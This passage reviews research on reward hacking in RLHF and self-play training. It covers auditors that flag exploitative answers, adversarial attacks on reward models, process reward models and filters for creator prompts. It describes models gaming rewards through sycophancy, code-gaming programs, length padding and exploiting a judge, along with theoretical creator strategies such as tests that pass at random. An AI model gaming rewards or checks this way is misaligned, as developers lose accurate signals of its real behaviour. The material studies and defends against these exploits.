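| Standard RLHF | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| RLHF with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The auditor brought sycophancy to within 2.3 points of the starting model's level and kept nearly all the helpfulness that RLHF had added. Code gaming fell from 56.9 to 18.4 percent, which is still almost five times its starting rate. Beigi and colleagues' "standard" run apparently had no KL penalty, so their run with one is closer to usual RLHF practice. Compared with that run, sycophancy was 17 points lower with the auditor, and code gaming was 25 points lower.

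Beigi and colleagues also retrained the original reward model on the hacker's answers and ran RLHF again without the auditor. The hacker's examples helped there too, but less. The retrained reward model and the auditor both evaluate every answer, and both are fixed targets, since the auditor is frozen during the second stage. Beigi and colleagues nevertheless describe retraining as a one-time fix that a solver can eventually get around, and contrast it with the auditor's checks throughout training.

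The difference may instead come from what each method has to learn. The auditor only judges whether an answer is exploitative, while the retrained reward model must combine that judgment with everything else it measures in a single score. Tuning could also have helped, since Beigi and colleagues chose $\gamma$ separately for each task. Retraining, however, can also raise the scores of underrated answers, and the retrained model doesn't depend on a second network that fits only one reward model's activations.

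Reward hacking also spread between tasks. Training a hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. The experiment compared the trained models only with the starting model, so it doesn't show whether honest training on coding would have had a similar effect.

The auditor's skill transferred less well. Beigi and colleagues measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploitative one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfer between sycophancy and length bias, but only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer to or from coding. If a creator introduced new kinds of prompts, the solver could find exploits that the auditor had never learned to detect.

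### How the auditor learns what to flag

Nobody labels the hacker's answers by hand. Instead, Beigi and colleagues compare each one with the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt in the human preference data. They compute

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

and treat answers with a high $S$ as exploitative. $G$ is the amount by which the hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. It is zero if the hacker's score is no higher. $C$ compares two directions in activation space, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and one from the rejected answer to the hacker's. It equals 1 if they match exactly.

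Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the hacker's answer 3, so $G=1$. With $C=0.2$, $S$ is 0.8 and the hacker's answer probably becomes a training example of exploitation. With $C=0.9$, $S$ is only 0.1.

The rule therefore flags answers that beat the human-preferred one in an unfamiliar way, including some excellent ones. If two human-ranked answers to the primes question differ mainly in tone, a complete and correct list might lie in another direction. The rule also misses exploits that follow the human preference. If labelers tended to choose longer answers, padding would have a high $C$ and go unflagged. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

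They compared three ways of labeling. The full rule gave an average AUC of 0.82, $G$ alone gave 0.78, and task-specific checks gave 0.80. They also built a test in which genuine answers had a low $C$ and exploitative ones had a high $C$. The AUC fell only to 0.79, so the auditor does more than measure $C$.

An auditor that treated every one of the hacker's answers as exploitative still reached 0.74 and cut sycophancy to 40.3 percent. This result is less reassuring because all the good examples come from the preference data and all the bad ones from the hacker, so the auditor may partly be learning to recognize who wrote an answer.

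The averages of 0.89 and 0.21 probably overstate the auditor's performance too, because the genuine answers in that test came from the same pool as the auditor's good training examples. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates of 4.4 to 8.6 percent on high-scoring answers. Rates that low would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same answers, above the 0.79 to 0.84 reported for the three tasks, so the error rates must come from an easier test.

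### A frozen auditor and GPT-4 as judge

Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor in the second stage because, they argue, the hacker has already put it under more pressure than RLHF will. Their settings make this less certain. The solver's KL penalty had a weight of 0.05, half the hacker's, which gave it more freedom to drift, although its learning rate was also half the hacker's. With the auditor frozen, the gated reward is a fixed function of the answer, so enough training could over-optimize it like any other proxy. In the published training curves for Llama-3.1-8B, true performance did not diverge from the reward, but with longer training the solver might still learn to fool the auditor.

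GPT-4 classified which programs counted as code gaming, and GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. A solver that learned subtler ways to cheat could score better with both judges. Some other measures don't depend on these judges. The solver trained with the auditor passed more held-out tests than the one trained with standard RLHF, and its summaries matched the reference summaries slightly better (25.0 compared with 24.1). If the solver had only learned to hide its cheating, those measures would probably not have improved.

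### Reward models that disagree

Bukharin and colleagues, at Nvidia and Georgia Tech, use a second reward model to decide which answers are bad. In their system, Adv-RM, an adversary writes answers that the target model $R_1$ scores above average and the second model $R_2$ scores as low as possible. If an answer's $R_1$ exceeds the average for ordinary answers to the prompt, the adversary earns

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}=R_1-\lambda R_2$$

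An answer below that average receives a lower reward than any answer above it. Bukharin and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. With $\lambda=10$, an answer that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second receives a reward of 21, while an answer that scores 1 on both receives −9.

The adversary found crude faults in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79 and 100 percent of the attacks on each reward model. The language model Llama 405B was a much worse check on the reward model that gave gibberish high scores, confirming only 24 percent of the attacks while people confirmed 83 percent.

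Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary answer beats an adversarial one, then retraining from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Solvers trained with the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, but their best results were only slightly better. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks are too similar to one another. The process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as conventional RLHF.

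Disagreement between the reward models reliably indicates a bad answer only when it is extreme. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary answers, compared with −0.70 among the adversary's answers. Adv-RM also misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. This may explain why it is less effective against sycophancy, since models trained on similar preferences could share a bias towards agreeing with the user. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Adv-RM lowered sycophancy to 47.6 percent and code gaming to 36.4 percent, but it performed worse than both the auditor and the reward model retrained on the hacker's answers.

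### Finding underrated answers too

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for good answers the reward model scores low and bad answers it scores high. REFORM steers a language model's choice of words instead of training an adversary by reinforcement learning. To find good answers with low scores, it starts with a model that usually gives good answers. At each step, the model proposes its most probable next tokens, and REFORM picks the one that gives the unfinished answer the lowest reward. To find bad answers with high scores, it uses a model trained on flipped preferences and picks the token that gives the highest reward.

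A second term is supposed to keep the text fluent. In the published formula for low-scoring answers, however, the method minimizes

$$r(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi(y|x)$$

which favors improbable words. Fluency requires a minus sign before the second term.

A steered answer counts as a failure of the reward model if its score reverses the original pair's ranking, for example if a rewritten version of the preferred answer scores below the rejected one. Pathmanathan and Huang built new pairs from 5 percent of the original ones, which enlarged Anthropic's preference dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and then retrained the reward model on the enlarged set.

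On average, padding, repetition and misspellings affected the new model's rankings less, though this was only partly true of capitalized words. Its accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on Anthropic's data and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the repair may not have reduced accuracy.

REFORM labels an answer according to the model that wrote it. But steering a good model towards low scores can make it write answers that deserve low scores, and training on these as good answers would teach the reward model to prefer worse ones. Pathmanathan and Huang checked steered answers with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, and suggest human labeling as a further safeguard.

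### Planting mistakes in reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so an adversary can attack one step at a time. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to turn correct steps in worked solutions to math problems into incorrect ones. For example, it might change "119 is 7 times 17, so it is not prime" to "119 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime".

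The generator earns 1 point if the process reward model accepts the incorrect step and 0 if it rejects the step. If the altered step is still correct, the generator loses 1 point. The process reward model gains 1 point for each correct verdict and loses 1 for each incorrect one. Half of the steps it trains on are unaltered, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator.

A set of rules determines whether the altered step is wrong. The rules compare the step with the original using symbolic algebra and numerical evaluation, and check for errors such as division by zero or mismatched units. Because these labels don't depend on a learned reward model, they are harder for the generator to exploit. But they require a correct original step and a subject in which rules can detect a mistake, so the method wouldn't extend easily to questions of taste.

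Juneja and colleagues used the trained model to guide four solvers on five math benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest rival process reward model, and an average of 5.3 points on JEEBench, whose problems differ from the training data. Their published scores give smaller average gains of 2.3 points overall, with the benchmarks weighted equally, and 3.1 points on JEEBench. One of the rival's reported averages must be wrong, because it is 12.6 points below the trained model's average, but the rival is never more than 6.4 points behind on any single benchmark.

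On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, the new model did no better than its rival, so its advantage came entirely from less familiar problems. Gemma-3-12B scored 58.6 percent on JEEBench after reinforcement learning with the new model as the reward, compared with 51.6 percent with the rival and 48.2 percent with a reward based only on final answers. Juneja and colleagues also found that their model's verdicts on individual steps matched human labels more often than the other models' verdicts did.

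The process reward model still missed some kinds of error. In one case it accepted a proof that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs do not alternate with every term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator has trouble inserting mistakes of this type, in which case the reward model would have seen few of them in training.

### A grader that improves inside the loop

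*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader, called a detector, to decide whether a document supports an answer. The detector first learns from human-labeled examples. A generator then learns to write unsupported answers that the detector often misses, and the detector trains on those. The detector trains this way for several rounds as the generator keeps improving.

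The generator's reward is one minus the detector's success rate over ten attempts, so an unsupported answer that the detector catches three times gets 0.7. If the detector never catches it, the reward is zero, because the example may be too hard to learn from.

The detector's F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, was 72.9 after the first round and 74.3 after the third, close to GPT-4o's 74.5. A detector trained by reinforcement learning on human-labeled examples instead of a generator's answers scored 70.1. On another benchmark, Yang and colleagues tested the detector against a frozen generator. Its score rose from 82.5 to 83.3 in the first round but fell to 73.6 in the second. Against a generator that was also learning, it reached 84.4, so the generator's progress mattered more than additional training.

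The generator could also easily earn a reward without producing a hallucination. If it wrote an answer that the document supported, the system would still label the answer a hallucination, so the generator would be rewarded when the detector correctly accepted it. To prevent this, an answer must either omit the correct answer recorded in a question-answering dataset or mention names that appear in neither the question nor the document.

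When Yang and colleagues removed these checks, the generator earned the top reward, but none of the ten answers they inspected contained a hallucination, compared with nine out of ten when the checks were in place. The detector relies on outside information from the human labels at the start and the dataset's recorded answers, although Yang and colleagues say it improves without external supervision.

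### Training all three players

If the creator, the solver and the reward model all learned, the game could find new prompts and repair the scoring errors that appear on them. J-Zero, by Chu and colleagues, comes closest to this. In each iteration, the creator trains for 5 steps, the solver for 15 and the judge for 8. The creator has the lowest-reward objective, but the solver trains only on the new prompts whose answers vary most in score. The system therefore combines low reward with a measure much like eva's informativeness.

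Chu and colleagues train the judge on two kinds of answer pairs, ranking the answers in each pair by how they were produced. One kind compares the solver's answer with the creator's, and removing these pairs lowered the overall benchmark average by 0.97 points. The other kind compares an answer assembled from subtasks with one produced in a single attempt, and removing these lowered the average by 1.64 points. The judge also improved on RM-Bench, an outside test of reward models.

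J-Zero has no counterpart to the hacker in Beigi and colleagues' system, so no player looks for answers that the judge misrates. People don't label any of the new prompts either. Human preferences enter through the existing Skywork reward model that the judge starts from. Chu and colleagues used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training, which provided another outside check.

Other systems with three roles change less. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a creator, solver and judge that evolve together, but the judge's weights stay fixed. Instead, the judge revises a written list of criteria after comparing the solver's answers, and it can add penalties for observed reward hacking. From the second step onwards, half of each batch comes from an existing set of tasks. In safety training, *TriPlay-RL* updates an attacker,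 a defender and an evaluator in turn.

Adding an auditor could also change which prompts the creator looks for. If the auditor cuts the rewards for overrated answers, a lowest-reward creator gains from prompts where the solver exploits the reward model, which it would otherwise avoid. A regret creator would also favor these prompts whenever the solver gives both exploitative and genuine answers, because the cut widens the gap between their rewards. The solver would then get more practice on those prompts. There seems to be no experiment on this yet.

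### What has to come from people

Training a reward model on its own rankings reinforces them whether or not they are right, so correcting a wrong ranking requires outside information. Rules about how an answer was produced can provide some of this information, but someone still has to check that the rules match human judgment.

The original human comparisons should therefore stay in the training data. Adv-RM and REFORM both keep them and add a much smaller number of new pairs. That would not be enough in a three-player game, because the old comparisons provide little information about prompts the creator has just written, so people would have to judge some answers to those prompts too. They could start with high-scoring answers from an adversary, since training would reinforce any mistakes in those scores. They would also need to judge a random sample, in case the adversary and the reward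 model share a blind spot.

Developers would need another set of human judgments that they never use for training. If the reward model agrees with these judgments less and less while the solver's reward rises, the players are probably drifting together away from human preferences. Suppose people judge 400 new pairs of responses in each round, and the reward model agrees with 75 percent of their choices. The standard error is about 2 points, so a drop of 10 points in the next round would be hard to explain by chance, while a drop of 3 points could easily be noise. The pairs should include responses to the creator's latest prompts, because a reward model can stay accurate on old prompts while it fails on the ones that now dominate training.

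## Filtering the creator's prompts to prevent collapse

A more accurate reward model can't help much with a prompt that has no good answer. Many creator–solver systems therefore use a prompt filter to select which of the creator's prompts enter training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of the filter and of each player's reward. It used short programs because running a program shows whether a task is valid and what the right answer is.

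### Changing the filter and the rewards separately

In the main task, the creator writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles. Pu and colleagues varied three things:

- The solver earns either 1 for matching the true output and 0 otherwise, or the share of its 16 answers that agree with the one being graded.
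- The creator earns one minus the solver's accuracy, which is a lowest-reward objective. That accuracy comes from comparing eight new answers with either the true output or the output that the creator claimed its program would print.
- The filter, when on, runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs succeed and print the same thing. When off, it admits anything the system can read as a task.

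Chen and colleagues also rewarded agreement in their arithmetic game. They decided against grading the solver by the creator's own answers because the same model plays both roles and is equally likely to be wrong in either.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language that the model had not seen. The language has 15 operators and two integer variables, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. For example, if $x=2$ and $y=3$, ADD(x, MUL(x, y)) equals 8. The table shows final accuracy for the seven combinations they ran, out of eight possible. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

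| Filter | Creator graded by | Solver graded by | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
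| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, a solver trained with the filter but never shown a correct answer scored within 4 points of one graded against correct answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every reward. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable and that none of the rewards they tried is enough without one.

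The second half of that conclusion doesn't hold in the artificial language, where solvers graded on the true output stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter. The filter's benefit is also less certain there. Accuracy was 0.58 without the filter and 0.60 with it, and this difference could easily be chance, since the test had 150 expressions and each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points.

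### Two routes to collapse

A solver rewarded for agreement among its own answers can collapse by agreeing on wrong ones. Suppose a program prints the sum of the primes below 10, which is 17, but 10 of the solver's 16 answers are 18 because they count 1 as a prime. Each wrong answer gets a reward of 0.625 and each right one gets 0.375, so training makes 18 more likely. Once all 16 answers are 18, they all get a reward of 1. The training method learns only from differences in reward within the group, so it can no longer correct the mistake.

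Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the filter, the gap approached 1 within about 200 steps, which means the answers were nearly unanimous and nearly always wrong. They argue that ambiguous tasks make the problem worse because agreement is easiest on them. The solver then gets more reward on bad tasks than on good ones, so the reward doesn't push bad tasks out of training.

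The other route affects solvers graded on the true output. Suppose a program puts the words "two", "three" and "five" in a set and prints them as a list. Python can order a set of words differently each time it runs. If all six orders are equally likely, a solver that fully understands the program matches the recorded output only one time in six. The grader is correct about what the program printed, but its verdict doesn't measure the solver's ability. The creator receives a reward of about 0.83 for the task. As such programs filled the training pool, even grading on the true output stopped being useful. The artificial language can't produce ambiguous outputs, which explains why solvers graded on the true output didn't collapse there.

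### When the creator's grader knows the truth

Without a filter, a solver rewarded for agreement among its answers collapsed faster when the creator was graded on true outputs than when it was graded on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox, and they attribute it to the clean, well-structured programs that a creator writes when it has access to the truth. The solver's answers to a messy program scatter, so rewarding agreement pushes it only weakly toward any one answer. Its answers to a clean program converge quickly, but the reward doesn't depend on whether they are correct.

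This is hard to reconcile with the filtered runs, where the programs were also clean and agreement stayed close to accuracy. The reason may be simpler. A creator graded on the true output gets the most reward from programs whose output nobody can predict, so without a filter it could fill the pool with ambiguous tasks sooner. The paradox may also be specific to Python. In the artificial language, the solver paired with the truth-graded creator finished at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the solver paired with the other creator.

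### A filter that leaks

Few filters are perfect, so Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of invalid programs through. Neither player had access to the truth during training. At 5 percent, the gap between training reward and accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the validation test barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 percent but only 0.004 at 40 percent. A broader average that included other coding tasks remained slightly above its starting value even at 40 percent, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

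The share of invalid tasks in training depends on how many invalid programs the creator writes, as well as on the filter's leak rate. With a 5 percent leak, about 5 percent of the admitted tasks are invalid if half of the creator's programs are invalid, and 31 percent if 90 percent are. A creator that gets more reward from invalid tasks will tend to raise this share. This feedback may be why self-play tolerates errors poorly. By contrast, Pu and colleagues cite another group's finding that, on a fixed set of tasks, training with up to 15 percent wrong labels recovered most of the usual gains.

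The 5 percent leak may also harm validation accuracy. When Pu and colleagues trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then introduced the leak, accuracy at step 450 was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when they kept the strict filter. They give no error bars, so it is unclear why a leak that started later did more damage.

The strict filter prevented collapse, but the solver's progress still slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440. By then, fewer than 1 percent of the creator's tasks were both valid and suitably difficult. Admitting invalid tasks didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead. A shortage of useful new prompts could also have contributed to eva's diminishing gains.

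### A creator that wins without teaching anything

A filter of this kind checks that a task is valid, but a valid task can still be useless. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, published in December 2025, Wei, Sun and colleagues argue that a sufficiently clever creator could exploit this. Their creator plants a bug in a real code repository and supplies the tests that a repair must pass. The solver tries eight times to fix it. If a fraction $s$ of the attempts succeed, the creator earns $1-1.8s$, but it loses 0.8 if they all succeed or all fail. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the creator's expected reward for a valid bug is

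$$R(p)=1-1.8p-1.8(1-p)^8$$

The last term penalizes the probability that all eight attempts fail. The formula peaks at 0.37 when $p$ is about 0.26, although the paper puts the best success rate closer to 0.2.

The creator could have a dominant strategy, one that gives it the best result whatever the solver does. It could write a test that ignores the solver's work and passes at random 26 percent of the time. If the task were to write a program that lists the primes between 100 and 130, a correct program and an empty file would each pass 26 percent of the time. The creator would keep earning its maximum reward, and the solver would have nothing to learn.

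Running the test twice would expose the randomness, but the creator could avoid this by computing the verdict from the text of the solver's program. The same program would then always get the same result, while different programs would get unrelated ones. If the rules require the original, bug-free code to pass, the creator can add an exception for that exact text. Even if the creator can't change the tests, it could hide a random failure in the code and scramble the whole repository so that the solver can't find it. Wei and colleagues concede that this last strategy isn't strictly dominant, because the solver could still make the code worse, though it has no reason to.

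In their second strategy, tunnel vision, the creator picks one kind of task and adjusts a single setting to keep it difficult, so the solver never practices anything else. Suppose the creator asks whether each of $n$ numbers is prime, and the solver judges each number correctly 95 percent of the time. With 26 numbers, the solver gets the whole list right about 26 percent of the time. If practice raises its accuracy to 99 percent, the creator can return the success rate to about 26 percent by asking about 134 numbers. Every task has a correct answer and suitable difficulty, so it would pass a validity check and also look promising to a creator that seeks regret.

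Wei and colleagues present both strategies as theoretical. They note that a creator unaware of how its training works might never find the first, however capable it is. There is already evidence of something like the second. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a creator to write mathematical statements and a solver to prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. The creator drifted towards long statements of the form "A or B or C". These made up more than 80 percent of its problems, but less than 10 percent of the human-derived problems the solver was meant to prove. The solver could prove many of them, but they didn't help it with the human-derived ones.

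Bailey and colleagues fixed this with a "guide", a frozen copy of the starting model that rates each new problem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved target. A curve fitted to the results predicts that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 percent of the target problems with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. The difference is only slightly larger than the fit's variation of about 1.1 points. The guide kept the problems much closer to human ones in length and form, but it depended on human judgment, because the researchers read the creator's problems during a long trial run and revised the guide's instructions whenever they found a new flaw.

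Wei and colleagues recommend limiting self-play by having the creator work from large, varied collections of real material and stay close to its original instructions. Their experiments support the use of real material. When the creator received only a general instruction to add bugs, it made trivial one-line changes. The best results came from a version that also drew on each repository's history.

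They also found that rewarding the creator for difficulty brought almost no benefit over rewarding it only for valid bugs. A developer could therefore drop the difficulty reward, and with it the incentive for both strategies, without losing much, at least over the 150 training steps they ran.

### What a few human examples change

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) tests whether a small amount of human data keeps a creator from drifting. Its method, R-Few, builds on R-Zero, the reasoning game with separate creator and solver models. Before writing a question, the creator sees zero to five questions drawn at random from a small human-labeled collection. The solver trains on medium-difficulty questions from both the creator and the human collection, with extra weight on the human ones.

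The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. SPICE is a game in which the creator bases its questions on documents, and General-Reasoner was trained on the full human collection without a game.

| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | None | 51.4 | 55.4 |
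| R-Few, 1 percent | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 percent | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, using 5 percent of the human data worked about as well as using all of it, but R-Few performed much worse than General-Reasoner and slightly worse than SPICE with the smaller model. Real documents may therefore be as effective as human questions at anchoring a creator.

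The examples also kept the creator's questions varied. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in two-word phrases fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the questions became much longer. R-Few's questions became harder, but their length and variety stayed stable.

It isn't clear which use of the human data mattered most. Yu and colleagues tested R-Few without creator training, without the creator's initial fine-tuning and without the selection of medium-difficulty questions. They didn't test giving human questions to only one of the two players. The paper also describes a reward for writing questions similar to the human ones, but the published formula and algorithm omit it. The results are therefore evidence for showing the creator human examples, but they provide little evidence about rejecting prompts that don't resemble those examples.

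### Prompts that no program can check

In preference training, a request for advice or a poem has many good answers, and no program can confirm that the request is worth training on. The problem of ambiguous tasks, such as the guessing question about primes, also arises here. Collapse through agreement takes a different form, because a reward model's score for an answer doesn't depend on the solver's other answers. The closest equivalent is a solver that gives every prompt the same kind of answer, one that the reward model scores too highly.

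The claim that a strict filter is enough doesn't seem to extend to open-ended tasks. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained a creator and a solver on open-ended tasks drawn from Wikipedia articles, with a frozen copy of the starting model as judge. The judge admits a task only if it concerns the article and names its subjects clearly enough for the solver to look them up. After three rounds, Qwen3-8B's average on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 37.7 to 43.1.

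Without the filter, the creator drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article, and the average ended at 37.4. Removing a penalty for long answers while keeping the filter did more damage, lowering the average to 32.8. The solver learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers, and a good filter can't make up for an exploitable reward on open-ended tasks.

A model can also rate prompts for clarity and solvability. *Multi-Agent Evolve* admits only prompts that its judge rates at least 0.7 out of 1. Removing this filter lowered the average benchmark score from 59.87 to 56.15, close to the untrained model's 55.33. On benchmarks unrelated to the example questions, the average fell from 43.96 to 33.14. Most of these benchmarks have definite answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about preference training.

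A strict cutoff also differs from Language Self-Play's quality score, which is part of the creator's reward and can be outweighed by difficulty. However, a clarity rating would not stop tunnel vision, because a request to classify 134 numbers is clear. The creator may also learn what the filter accepts. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), where the creator writes tasks for an AI agent, the share of tasks that passed a rule-based filter rose from about 45 to 80 percent during training. This could mean that the tasks improved or only that the creator learned the rules.

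Another option is to judge a prompt by the scores of its answers. In *R.I.P.*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assume that bad prompts produce answers of low and uneven quality, so they drop a prompt if its rejected answer scores too low or if the gap between the preferred and rejected answers is too wide. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *R.I.P.* reports that filtering improved results over unfiltered data by 9.4 percent on length-adjusted AlpacaEval and 8.7 percent on Arena-Hard. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) uses the same method for synthetic prompts without a checkable answer.

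This filter is nearly the opposite of eva's rule, which favors prompts with wide gaps. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applies it to conversations with real users, requiring a gap of at most 1 and a rejected score of at least −1. The paper explains that wide gaps often come from prompts with several possible interpretations. In the earlier batch of three prime-number prompts, those limits would keep only the easy question, rejecting the request to list the primes because its gap is 2.0 and the guessing question because its worst score is −1.1.

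Both rules improved results in their own experiments, perhaps because the prompt collections differed. In a messy collection, a wide gap may usually mean an ambiguous prompt, while in a cleaner one it may mean an inconsistent solver. A creator's prompts can shift from one case to the other during training, so neither rule is safe unless someone reads a sample of the prompts.

Keeping only the creator's prompts that resemble real user prompts would probably limit drift, but real prompts are not always good. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* excluded users with more than 100 conversations because many of their prompts came from programs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe, discards about a third of the examples in a widely used human preference dataset before using the remaining prompts for RLHF. A strict similarity rule would also reject the unfamiliar prompts that a creator is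 supposed to find.

Human review is too slow for every prompt but practical as a check on an automatic filter. If 5 percent of the admitted prompts are bad, a reviewer who reads 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Reviewers could also notice when the prompts cover too narrow a range by reading the sample as a whole, since each prompt may look reasonable on its own.

| Filter | Evidence so far |
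|---|---|
| Clarity and solvability rating | Tested in a game with a language model as judge |
| Relevance to a source document | Tested in a game with open-ended tasks |
| Scores of the answers | Tested in preference training, but not against a creator that adapts to the filter |
| Closeness to real user prompts | Apparently untested as a filter; R-Few tested human examples as guidance |
| Human review | Apparently untested as a filter; Bailey and colleagues used it to improve an automatic rating |

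None of these tests combines a learning creator, a filter and a reward model trained on human preferences. Researchers could test this combination directly by repeating Pu and colleagues' design with two reward models of different quality, each with and without a filter, and having people judge the solvers' answers.
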